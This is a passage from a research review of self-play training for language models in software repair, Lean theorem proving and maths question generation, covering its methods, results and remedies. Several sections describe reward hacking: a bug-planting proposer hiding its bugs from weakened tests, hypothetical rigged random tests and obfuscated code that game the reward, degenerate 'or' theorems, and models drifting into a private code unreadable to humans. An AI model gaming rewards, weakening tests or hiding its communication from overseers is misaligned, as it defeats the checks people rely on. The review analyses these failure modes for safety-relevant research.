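Wei and colleagues also trained the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning on issues and tests that people had written or selected, using the same repositories and settings. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. They estimate the standard error of a paired comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, so a small lead at any one step is weak evidence, but a lead on both benchmarks over the whole run is stronger evidence. They could not extend the training much further because the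 model eventually began to produce gibberish.

How much the solver learned depended on the proposer's prompt. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1, and the solver learned least. Asking for large deletions worked better, and mixing deletions with reversed historical fixes worked best. The difficulty reward penalizes bugs that the solver always repairs, but it evidently did not steer the proposer away from one-line edits during these runs.

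### What each role's training contributes

Training only the proposer made the model worse at repairing software, and training only the solver on saved bugs helped less than training both roles. Wei and colleagues attribute the advantage of training both to the steady supply of new bugs and to what the model learns by planting them, such as which tests cover which functions, but the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

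The reward ablation is more relevant to the conflict between the roles. Wei and colleagues replaced the proposer's solve-rate reward with +1 for a valid package and −1 for an invalid one, regardless of how the solver did. The model performed almost as well, and they call the advantage of the solve-rate reward slight and largely negligible.

Besides the noise in the solve rate, they point out that bugs that are too easy or too hard waste computing time but do no harm, so the solver can tolerate a poorly calibrated mix of bugs, as it does when training on human-written issues. The proposer also keeps changing under the simpler reward, because it shares weights with a solver that is still learning.

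If this result holds for longer runs, it is good news for safety, because a proposer that earns the same reward for every valid bug has no incentive to make the solver fail. Removing that incentive barely reduced performance here. But the proposer would still be learning to plant bugs and hide them from tests. It is prompted not to write comments that reveal the bug was deliberate, and a bug package is invalid if its weakened tests hide nothing. The same weights are later used to repair code for users. Wei and colleagues warn that people could misuse a model with these skills, but their evaluations cover only repair, so they don't show whether the model weakens tests during ordinary work.

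### How a proposer could win without teaching

Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable proposer could earn its maximum expected reward indefinitely while the solver learned nothing useful. In chess or Go, by contrast, both players can keep looking for better moves, and each improvement gives the opponent something new to learn.

One way is to make success depend on chance. If the proposer can write the tests, it can add one that passes at random 26% of the time, whatever the solver does. Requiring tests to give the same result each time would not prevent this, because a test could compute a number from the text of the solver's code and pass if the number fell in a certain range. That test would be consistent for any given piece of code, but its results across eight different repairs would be effectively random. If the original code also has to pass, the proposer can write an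 exception for it into the test.

Because of that exception, the solver can pass reliably only by restoring the original code character for character, which is very unlikely after a large deletion.

Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files before grading, which blocks the simplest version of the trick. The proposer still writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results, so it might be able to hide the trick in one of those. Wei and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't change the tests. The proposer adds a random failure to the software itself, then scrambles the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver can't find the failure.

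This argument assumes that the proposer is free to write almost any program and that it discovers the strategy, either by reasoning about its situation or by trial and error. The last version also assumes that the proposer can obscure code beyond the solver's ability to understand it without failing the validity checks.

The proposer needs much less freedom for the other strategy, which Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision. It settles on one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust and ignores all others. In their long-multiplication example, the proposer can keep lengthening the numbers, but the solver presumably can't learn to multiply numbers of any length. The solver's progress eventually stops while the proposer keeps earning its best expected reward.

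The example suits Absolute Zero better than software repair, because a solver repairing software can run a program to do the multiplication. For software, they suggest hiding one type of bug under increasingly obscure code. A proposer could also chain together several tasks of medium difficulty and require the solver to complete all of them. A solver that succeeds at each task 80% of the time has a 26% chance of completing a chain of six. If its success rate rises to 90%, lengthening the chain to thirteen tasks brings that chance back to about 25%.

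The argument for tunnel vision depends on three assumptions: task difficulty has no upper limit, the solver's ability has one, and nothing in the reward favours variety. The first two are plausible for many kinds of task, and the third is true of the reward formula here.

Neither strategy has a higher expected reward than the best instructive bugs. An instructive bug with a 26% chance of repair has the same expected reward, about 0.37, as a test that passes at random 26% of the time. Training would favour the random test only gradually, as instructive bugs stopped being rewarded, and only if the proposer had found it by chance.

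### Theory and observation

Wei and colleagues present both strategies as theoretical and report neither from their own runs. They did observe simpler failures, including the one-line bugs and the gibberish. When they tried having the model write issue descriptions, the text copied the tests, made little sense and converged on the same few patterns. They blame the poor descriptions on the base model's limited writing ability and a reward that did not encourage quality or variety.

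*Socratic-SWE* later reran their method on a 9B model, and the gains levelled off, as expected from tunnel vision. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6% to 47.0% in three rounds but only to 48.0% after five. However, the paper's own system, whose proposer has a different reward, also nearly stopped improving by the fifth round, at 52.0%. Both used a fixed set of repositories, and the paper's explanation is that little was left to learn from them.

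A similar system provides more direct evidence of drift. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained a 7B model to plant and repair bugs in short Python programs, with no restrictions on the proposer's edits. They tested the model on bugs from four sources: people, two language models, and people editing a language model's code. The proposer's bugs became harder, and the solver got better at repairing bugs from a fixed version of the proposer. But on bugs from the four outside sources, the solver's performance rose at first and later fell, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

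The difficulty reward in this system was the same for one, two or three successes in four attempts, so the proposer had no particular incentive to aim for very low solve rates. Choi and colleagues conclude that the cause was a reward based only on unit tests, which can detect that a program is broken but not whether the bug is realistic. Using separate weights did not help. The average repair rate was 20.9% with shared weights and 19.6% with separate ones, both below the untrained model's 25.8%. In the paper's main results, however, self-play with shared weights reached 29.1%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which may come from testing different stages of training.

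This drift resembles tunnel vision because the tasks stay suitably difficult but become less useful. However, the study doesn't show that the proposer settled on a single kind of bug, and nothing in it suggests a deliberate strategy. Bailey and colleagues saw a similar drift towards convoluted theorems.

### Keeping the proposer away from its best strategy

As a first remedy, Wei and colleagues propose basing the tasks on large and varied real-world material, such as code repositories or documents. Their results give this some support, since the best bugs came from historical fixes.

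Choi and colleagues tested a stronger form of it. They collected 900 reference bugs from the same four kinds of source as the test bugs, rewarded the proposer for edits that resembled them, and mixed some of them into the solver's practice. The average repair rate rose from 29.1% to 36.1%. Each measure alone added less than 2 points. Most of the improvement was on bugs from the two language models, while the rate on human-written bugs rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%. Anchoring the proposer to real examples helped, but less on human-written bugs than would be expected if unrealistic tasks were the problem.

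Choi and colleagues restricted the proposer to a set of standard code mutations, which is different from grounding it, and the solver did worse than with free self-play on all four sources.

The second remedy is to limit self-play itself. Wei and colleagues want the proposer to stay close to the strategy its instructions describe. They would let it learn to pass the checks and roughly judge difficulty, but stop training well before it finds the best way to exploit the reward. This conclusion is awkward for a paper about training superintelligent agents, because AlphaZero became superhuman by exploiting the rules of its games as fully as it could.

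They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the training regularly returns to language that people use. Two copies of a model can communicate more efficiently in a private code, and the reward would not keep that code understandable to humans.

The paper remarks that a proposer unaware of its setting may not find the winning strategies, but this unawareness is only a weak safeguard. The prompts already tell the proposer that its bugs will train a "bug-fixing AI system". They don't tell it that its reward depends on how often that system fails, though a capable model might guess this.

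### SWE-growth adds a fixed teacher

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the proposer's reward. It adds a teacher, a separate model that attempts the same repairs and stays fixed during training. The proposer and the solver start from the same 30B model but have separate weights.

They first measured how often ordinary self-play produced a learning signal. The solver made four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on 3, so 79% of the groups of attempts gave GRPO no signal. In a later sample from the same system, the share was about 51%, so it varies a lot with the bugs and the stage of training. The teacher repaired 17 of the 47 unsolved bugs at least once, so many were difficult but not impossible.

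SWE-growth uses the teacher's results to decide how the solver should learn from each bug:

1. If the solver fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the solver learns to imitate the teacher's repairs.
2. The solver then tries the selected bugs again.
3. If its new attempts include both successes and failures, and the teacher still does better, the bug goes into reinforcement learning.

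The proposer receives 1 for a valid bug that qualifies for either kind of training, 0 for any other valid bug, and a penalty for most invalid ones. It therefore gets no reward for making the solver fail unless the teacher does better. This is close to the regret reward that Dennis and colleagues used for mazes, with the teacher in place of the second learner.

Liang and colleagues don't test the two winning strategies, but both should get less reward under their scheme. If the teacher can't understand a scrambled codebase either, the proposer gets no reward for scrambling it. Tunnel vision is rewarded only until the tasks become too hard for the teacher or the solver catches up. Random tests are harder to rule out with so few attempts. If a test passes half the time regardless of the repair, and each model makes one set of four attempts, the bug qualifies by luck about 35% of the time. A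 bug that the teacher always repairs and the solver repairs half the time would qualify about 94% of the time.

The table shows the results after the last round of the main comparison. All three trained versions first learned from successful repairs by another model, Kimi K3.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 29.1 | 13.1 |
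| Self-play SWE-RL with teacher's repairs | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| SWE-growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |
| Teacher | 38.5 | 42.1 |

The method in the third row is the most informative comparison because it also learns from the teacher's repairs, but keeps the original proposer reward and trains on all bugs with mixed results. SWE-growth's lead of 1.8 points on SWE-bench Pro is statistically significant across three evaluation runs, but those runs repeated only the testing. The training was also very small, with only 101 source issues and 14 weight updates to the solver in the first round. The modest gain from Self-play SWE-RL here is therefore weak evidence of how it performs at the scale that Wei and colleagues used.

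Training made the proposer's bugs easier, an effect that a reward for difficulty would discourage. The solver repaired 24% of the trained proposer's bugs in all four attempts, compared with 9% of an untrained proposer's. For the teacher, the share rose from 39% to 60%. Among the bugs that the solver repaired in only some attempts, the teacher did better on all 9 from the trained proposer and on 6 of 10 from the untrained one. The samples are small, but the changes fit a reward for bugs that the teacher can repair more reliably than the solver.

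The teacher doesn't have to be stronger overall than the solver. Training with a 9B teacher raised the solver's score on SWE-bench Pro from 195 to 208 of 688 tasks, even though the teacher solved slightly fewer tasks than the solver did at the start. The trained solver solved 25 tasks that neither model had solved before, although some of these would be expected by chance from a new attempt.

A fixed teacher also limits what counts as a good task. SWE-growth discards any bug that the teacher can't repair, even if the solver could have learned to repair it, a limitation that Liang and colleagues acknowledge. As the solver overtakes the teacher on more kinds of bug, fewer tasks qualify, and someone has to supply a better teacher or a different one.

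## Self-Guided Self-Play: long training runs in theorem proving

Tests can only show that a repair works in the cases they cover. Mathematics has a stricter verifier. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the theorem's assumptions and from established results. A theorem in Lean looks like this:

theorem lean_workbook_36081 (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) : 1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2

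A real number x and the assumption that it lies between 0 and 1 come after the name. The conclusion to prove follows the last colon.

A proposer only has to write the theorem statement, because the checker can grade any proof without a reference answer. Wrong proofs earn no reward, but a correct proof of a pointless theorem earns full reward. For example, if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them and the checker accepts the proof.

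### Earlier provers that set their own theorems

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) presented Minimo, a language model that starts with random weights and is given only the axioms of a small area of mathematics, such as arithmetic or group theory. It works in a simpler proof language than Lean. One set of weights proposes theorems and guides the search for proofs. After each batch, the program labels as "hard" the tenth of proved theorems with the least likely proofs, and trains the proposer to write theorems that fit a given label. The program can then ask the proposer for hard theorems instead of rewarding it for difficulty.

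At first the model proved only 10–20% of its theorems, and with so little feedback it settled into proposing easy ones. Poesia and colleagues fixed this by also training the model on failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0, which is false, may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and the model can train on that result in both roles.

The theorems then stayed challenging, but mostly by getting longer. In group theory, where multiplying an element by e leaves it unchanged, one early theorem was e = e. By the last of five rounds, the theorem with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). The proof takes nine steps, but the theorem has almost no content, since every multiplication by e can be dropped. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the fixed library. The model could not save a result and build on it, so the easiest way to make a theorem harder was to make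 it longer. A follow-up, *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, adds a test of whether a theorem can be reused in later proofs and whether it makes other proofs more likely.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applied self-play to Lean, with one pretrained model as both proposer and solver. The proposer sees a proved theorem and a lemma from its proof, then writes a related theorem. The solver tries to prove the new theorem 32 times. The proposer then trains on the theorems it wrote that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. A theorem is most likely to fall in this range if the solver has about a 12% chance of proving it on each attempt, which is less than half of Absolute Zero's target.

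Dong and Ma added several rules to keep the theorems useful. The proof must use the given lemma. A filter removes the 20% of theorems with the shortest proofs relative to their statements, which discourages padded statements. Training also gives more weight to theorems that resemble the unproved ones in the dataset, because in early runs the proposer drifted towards algebraic manipulation even when it started from number theory. Some odd theorems still got through. For example, the model started from the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, which means the remainder is 0, and produced the weaker claim that the remainder is at most 1.

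STP proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method, which practised only on existing statements. Many of the statements are faulty translations that nobody could prove, and Dong and Ma estimate that the highest possible score is between 39% and 69%. A parallel experiment in Isabelle, another proof language, shows why it helped to practise on theorems the model had written itself. At one stage, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded, so the solver had almost nothing to learn from. But it proved at least 47% of the model's own theorems.

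*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, for the most difficult problems, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof generates millions of variants of each one and learns from them. Bailey and colleagues note that a fixed Gemini model writes these variants, so the proposer isn't trained. Together with a geometry system, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal.

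### A guide that scores the proposer's theorems

Bailey and colleagues wanted self-play to keep working over a long run on a fixed set of hard theorems. They argue that earlier systems stop improving because the proposer learns to earn its reward with needlessly complicated tasks. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (April 2026), adds a third role, the guide. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs. The solver and proposer train as separate copies, and the guide stays frozen.

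Each round has four steps:

1. For each target theorem that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the target and writes one simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide compares each new theorem with its target and scores it.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, and the proposer trains on its rewards.

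The proposer's reward is a product:

proposer's reward = difficulty reward × guide score

The difficulty reward is the same as Absolute Zero's, except that it also drops to 0 for theorems whose solve rates are in the top 30% of the batch. The guide score is:

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), or 0 if this is negative

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and measures how much the new theorem would help with the target. Complexity runs from 0 to 4 and concerns only the conclusion. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has assumptions it doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0. Three invented examples show how this works:

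| New theorem | Proofs found | Difficulty reward | Guide score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and directly useful | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| Loosely related, fairly complex, with a spare assumption | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 1.75 |
| Useful, but with several unrelated "or" clauses | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

Because the two parts multiply, a theorem's difficulty can't make up for its irrelevance. The code rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts no baseline. A theorem whose rescaled reward is 0 therefore produces no update, and becomes less likely only as others become more likely.

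The solver learns only from correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. Its reward doesn't depend on the guide's score or the proposer's reward.

Some of the guidance comes from outside the model. Bailey and colleagues wrote the scoring rules after a long trial run in which they looked for flaws in the proposer's theorems and changed the guide's prompt to penalize them. The original model gave its score in the right format only 55% of the time. They fixed this by fine-tuning the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, so the guide may have learned some of that model's judgment as well as the format.

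### The main run

The targets were 3,323 theorems, mostly automatically translated problems ranging from school to undergraduate level. The team had removed theorems that existing provers could prove easily and those that seemed impossible to prove. A target counted as solved once any attempt during training proved it.

To compare methods beyond the end of a run, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved:

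share solved after C attempts = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the limit that the curve approaches, C_mid is the number of attempts needed to reach half of the gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Self-Guided Self-Play had an estimated limit of 67.1%, which is 7% higher than that of the best reinforcement learning baseline, which trained the solver in the same way but only on the targets. Self-play passed the baseline's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds.

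The baseline left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-play solved almost 10% of these, but it used 8 million attempts, including attempts at the proposer's theorems.

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7B model had solved more targets than the 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves with four attempts at each. By then the 7B model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on its successes. The result shows that a long run can take a small model past a much larger one that gets only a few tries, but it doesn't make the smaller model the better prover.

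STP was ahead at first on the same targets, but Self-Guided Self-Play overtook it after about a million attempts, so an experiment that stopped earlier would have favoured STP.

These scores all come from the training targets. Solving those is the purpose of the method, but the scores don't measure how well the solver would do on new theorems. A related system that trains a prover together with a problem generator provides some evidence on this. *GAR* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score on ProofNet, a benchmark of college-level theorems, from 22.6% to 25.8% with 32 attempts per theorem.

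Bailey and colleagues also checked whether the proposer's theorems worked as stepping stones. For the last 300 targets that the solver proved, the theorems the proposer wrote for them were more often suitable for training as the solver got closer to proving the target. They point out that useful stepping stones would produce this pattern. But a solver that was simply improving at that kind of mathematics would also start proving the easier theorem before the target, whether or not practising on it helped.

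### Removing one part at a time

The comparisons with simpler versions provide stronger evidence.

| Version | Proposer sees a target? | What the proposer trains on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Difficulty × guide score | Limit of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | Difficulty only | Limit of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | Nothing | Worse than no guide, better than the baseline |
| No targets | No | Difficulty only | No better than the baseline |

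Without the guide, the proposer's theorems degenerated. After about 4 million attempts, it was writing many more theorems that the solver could learn from, but over 80% of them had conclusions joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. Their conclusions were also almost ten times as long as the targets'. With the guide, both measures stayed close to the targets'. In one example from late in training, both versions worked from the same target about the sides of a triangle. The guided proposer added an assumption about which side was longest, a case that a proof of the target would have to cover, while the unguided proposer wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

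The difficulty reward probably favours "or" because the solver can prove "A or B or C" by proving only one of the three claims, but it has to choose one that is provable. A proposer can join one provable claim to several false ones and get a true theorem that the solver often fails to prove. It can adjust the difficulty by adding more claims, as with the ever-longer multiplications that Wei and colleagues worried about.

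The guide prevented this with the help of instructions that explicitly described the problem. Under those instructions, a conclusion with several unrelated "or" clauses gets a complexity score of 3 or 4, which sets the reward to 0. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can enforce a rule against a known flaw over a long run, but not that the guide would recognize a new kind of useless theorem.

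The guide's effect on the results was also small. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data changed the estimated limit by about 1.1 points, so a 1.6-point gap between two fits could be mostly error. The guided version's lead throughout training is better evidence, though an early lead can persist in a running total. The team reports no repeated runs.

Letting the proposer see the target theorems mattered more than having a guide. The baseline's limit was about 60% if "7% higher" means percentage points, or about 63% if it means a proportion. Either way, the version without a guide kept most of the gain. When the proposer couldn't see the targets, the gain disappeared. It still wrote plenty of hard theorems that the solver could prove, but they were irrelevant to the targets.

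The solver soon exhausted the frozen proposer's theorems. That proposer did worse than the one without a guide, which trained only on difficulty and ended up writing mostly "or" statements. So the difficulty reward helped here, even though it caused the proposer's theorems to degenerate.

The degeneration did little damage compared with R-Zero's flawed questions, because Lean never accepts a wrong proof. A pointless theorem wastes computing time but doesn't teach the solver anything false.

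Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen guide won't be enough for the hardest theorems, because what counts as a useful stepping stone changes as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to prefer theorems that soon lead to a proof of the target. Later work has tested gradient-based rewards for the proposer on the same set of theorems.

### When the solver becomes too predictable

Two solvers with the same average accuracy can give the proposer very different feedback. If one has a 50% chance of proving each new theorem, the average reward under Absolute Zero's rule is 0.50. If another always proves half of the theorems and never proves the rest, the reward is 0 for every theorem, so the rewards don't show which ones were nearly right.

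When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which compares the attempts at each theorem with one another, as GRPO does, the solver's entropy fell quickly and its eight attempts at a theorem became nearly identical. Almost all solve rates were then 0 or 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The estimated limit was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play.

Becoming predictable does not lower the solver's reward, which counts only correct proofs. In this case it deprived the proposer of reward, even though the two roles had no conflict over whether a particular proof should succeed.

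The rule used in the main run avoids this, probably because it excludes theorems that the solver already proves more than half the time, and so stops reinforcing a proof well before the solver produces it every time. The solver's entropy still fell slowly when it trained on the targets alone, and stayed stable only when the proposer's theorems were added. Bailey and colleagues suspect that new theorems help keep the solver's attempts varied, which gives the proposer a clearer signal. They think CISPO could also work with a bonus for varied outputs or a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

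### When can self-play keep expanding?

Even the best run was heading for a limit of about two-thirds of its targets. In June 2026, Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, worked out conditions under which the number of theorems a solver can prove would keep growing exponentially. They treat theorems as points in an infinite network, with links between theorems that any solver of a given type would find about equally hard. Their proposer takes a theorem and moves to one of its neighbours at random. The result rests on five assumptions:

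1. Training starts from theorems with known proofs.
2. After training on a collection of theorems with known proofs, the solver can prove all but a small share ε of them with a probability of at least p.
3. The solver's success probabilities on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The proposer can find all the neighbours of any theorem.
5. For any finite group of theorems, at least a share 1/κ of its members' links lead outside the group.

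If the solver proves a theorem with probability p, it proves each neighbour with a probability of at least p/2. A modest number of attempts will therefore find a proof of the neighbour, and the solver can train on it in the next round. The fifth assumption ensures that the random moves keep reaching new theorems. Chen and Li prove that if ε is below 1/(2κ²), then with high probability the number of theorems that the solver can prove after t rounds is at least a constant times

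((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

For example, suppose every theorem has four neighbours and the network branches without loops. More than half of the links from any finite group then lead outside it, so κ = 2. If the solver fails to learn 5% of its training theorems, this minimum grows by a factor of (0.95 / 0.875)², or about 18%, per round. But if the theorems form a single line, such as ever-longer versions of one puzzle, only two links lead out of any stretch of it, however long. The fifth assumption then fails, so the guarantee no longer applies.

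Nobody knows whether real theorems form a network like this. The third and fourth assumptions are demanding, because together they give the proposer a reliable supply of theorems that are never much harder than the last. Actual proposers have to learn to find such theorems, and often fail. Chen and Li's proposer doesn't respond to the solver's results, so the model leaves out the difficulty rewards that proposers can exploit in practice. It also can't combine two known theorems into a third, as mathematicians do.

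Chen and Li point out that exponential growth could also consist entirely of increasingly complicated arithmetic problems. They therefore propose measuring variety by counting all the theorems within a few links of one that the solver can prove. They also design a proposer that favours neighbours leading to different parts of the network. For certain networks made of tight clusters, they prove an upper limit on how long this proposer takes to spread across all the clusters. With M theorems in each cluster and links to r other clusters, this limit is lower than the upper limit for random moves by a factor of roughly M/r². They don't prove that random moves need the longer time, and they haven't tested the new proposer on a real prover.

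## SOAR and CompassPlay: rewarding the proposer for the solver's progress

A learning-progress reward depends on how much the solver improves after practising, whereas a difficulty reward depends only on how often the solver currently fails at a task. Unlike a difficulty reward, a learning-progress reward requires reference tasks on which to measure the improvement and a way to estimate how much a proposed task contributes to it. The idea is older than language models. Schmidhuber's 1991 agent earned reward for improvements in its predictions, and *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) used a student's learning progress to help train a teaching policy, which then improved the training of other learning algorithms.

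### SOAR: train a copy and test it

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) starts from mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes almost no progress on these problems, because there are hardly any correct answers to reinforce. The paper's method, SOAR, has the proposer write easier problems that the solver can start learning from.

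The proposer and solver begin as copies of the same model, with separate weights. The proposer's prompt lists topics such as algebra and geometry but never shows the hard problems. It writes both a question and an answer, and no program checks the answer. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, which the system divides into four sets of 64.
2. A copy of the solver trains on each set for ten steps. The system repeats this four times per set, because such short training runs give noisy results.
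3. Each trained copy attempts the same 64 hard problems, drawn at random from the training half of the collection.
4. The system rewards the proposer for each set and discards the copies.

The reward is:

reward for a set = average accuracy of the copies trained on it − accuracy of the solver before training

Suppose the solver gets one of the 64 hard problems right, and the four copies trained on one set get 2, 3, 1 and 2 right. Their average is 2, one more than before, so the set earns 1/64, or about 0.016. All 64 questions in the set receive this reward, and the proposer becomes more likely to generate them if the reward is higher than the average for the other three sets. A useless question in a good set gets the same credit as the question that produced the gain, and training can separate the two only over many rounds.

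If the system discarded every copy, the solver would never improve. So when the proposer's average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, which is less than one extra problem in 64, the system promotes a copy trained on the best set, making it the new solver. The proposer's reward then depends on gains over this improved solver, so it has to propose problems that teach something else. In one run, the reward climbed until a promotion at around step 27, dropped, and climbed again until a second promotion at around step 86.

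The method is expensive. A full run of 200 rounds involves 3,200 short training runs and takes 32 GPUs at least two days.

### What SOAR's questions added

To test the questions, Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh solvers on them together with the hard training problems. The table shows how many held-out hard problems the solvers got right at least once in 32 attempts. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems.

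| What the solver trained on | MATH (%) | HARP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Also 128 questions from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Also 128 questions from SOAR's trained proposer | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Also the questions that led to promotions | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Also 6,750 questions from MATH's training set | 22.0 | 16.2 |

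The starting model scores above zero because a problem it failed 128 times can still have a small chance of success. Extra computing time did not replace the proposed questions, since a solver that made four times as many attempts at each hard MATH problem in training reached only 12.4%. The promotion questions also raised the score on OlympiadBench, a third collection that was not used to train the proposer. The score rose from 6.9% to 10.6% when the proposer had trained for MATH, and to 12.0% when it had trained for HARP.

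SOAR's advantage over the difficulty reward is less certain. The MATH scores had standard deviations of 3.7 points for SOAR's proposers and 7.5 for those rewarded for difficulty. Only three proposers were trained on the difficulty reward. Solvers learned almost nothing from the questions one of them wrote, but the other two did well.

That difficulty reward also targeted an unusually low solve rate. The paper uses Absolute Zero's formula with 32 attempts, which puts the target at about 11%, although Sundaram and colleagues describe it as about 50% in a summary of the work. The solve rate also measured agreement with the proposer's own unchecked answers, and every question received the average reward of its set. The experiment therefore doesn't show how SOAR would compare with a difficulty reward that targeted a higher solve rate and scored each question separately.

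Sundaram and colleagues estimated the number of distinct ideas in 128 questions from each proposer. They found about 35 for the untrained proposer and 32 to 35 for SOAR, but only 11 for the proposer trained with the difficulty reward.

Training the proposer mainly made its results more reliable. Some question sets from the untrained proposer worked about as well as SOAR's, but others did not. Learning to write useful questions didn't help the proposer solve the hard problems itself. Dineen and colleagues found the same with R-Zero's proposers. The published experiments all use a 3B model, though Sundaram mentions similar results with 8B models in the slides *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*.

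### Useful questions with wrong answers

Many of the questions that helped had wrong answers. Sundaram and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether each question was well-posed (complete and solvable) and whether the proposer's answer was correct.

| Source of questions | Well-posed (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 53.6 | 23.2 |
| Proposer rewarded for difficulty | 63.5 | 55.5 |
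| SOAR's trained proposer | 70.0 | 36.5 |
| Questions that led to promotions | 64.6 | 32.8 |

In one promotion question, a tarp for a 15-by-8-metre garden costs 10.50 per square metre, and the solver must find the least someone could pay for more than one tarp. The proposer's answer is 1,260, which is the price of one tarp. A solver that multiplies the three numbers earns full reward for a sound calculation that answers the wrong question. This may be how some wrong answers help a model that rarely gets any reward. Other promotion questions, such as solving for x in an equation that also contains an unknown y, have no definite answer.

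Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a solver that has stopped improving, a coherent question matters more than a correct answer. They base this on comparing proposers whose questions also differ in variety. They did not test it directly by correcting the answers while leaving the questions unchanged. The conclusion fits the result in *Questioning the Questions*, where repairing invalid questions made R-Zero's training much more effective. But it doesn't follow that wrong answers are harmless, and a solver that is already improving has more correct reasoning that they could damage.

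### Estimating progress from gradients

*CompassPlay*, from September 2026, estimates the gain from each task without training any copies. Let θ be the solver's weights, and let L_ref(θ) be its loss on reference problems with known solutions, which is lower when the solver assigns those solutions a higher probability. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed task with a verified solution. A training step of size η on that task would change the weights from θ to θ − ηg.

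A small change d in the weights changes the reference loss by about g_ref · d, where g_ref is the gradient of the reference loss. Substituting d = −ηg gives:

fall in reference loss = L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

The inner product g · g_ref multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A small step on the proposed task improves the solver on the reference problems if this sum is positive and makes it worse at them if the sum is negative. The approximation ignores terms of order η², so it is accurate only for small steps.

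Take a model with just two weights, x and y, and a reference loss of ½(x² + y²). At x = 3 and y = 4, the loss is 12.5 and its gradient is (3, 4). With η = 0.01, three proposed tasks would have these effects:

| Task | Gradient g | Inner product | Estimated fall in loss | Actual fall in loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 7 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.99 |
| B | (10, −2) | 22 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.43 |
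| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | −0.001 | 0 |

Task B has the highest inner product, but only because its gradient is seven times as long as A's. Most of B's step is in a direction that doesn't help with the reference problems. If both steps had a length of 0.1, A would lower the reference loss by about 0.49 and B by about 0.21.

CompassPlay therefore divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

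proposer's reward = (g · g_ref) / (|g| × |g_ref|)

The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction, whereas the inner product also depends on the length of g, which the proposer can influence. Solutions to which the solver assigns low probability tend to produce long gradients, so an inner-product reward could favour them even if they taught the solver little. In one run of each version, the cosine averaged 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics over the last quarter of training, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the inner product. The inner product was ahead on mathematics until about step 160, so a shorter experiment would have favoured it.

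The cosine also discards the length of g_ref, which shrinks as the solver masters the reference problems. A proposer can therefore keep earning a high reward even when the solver has little left to learn from those problems.

Both gradients describe learning by imitating a written solution, but the solver learns by reinforcement. CompassPlay tried replacing both with estimates of the reinforcement-learning gradient. That version took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93 and did worse, again in a single run.

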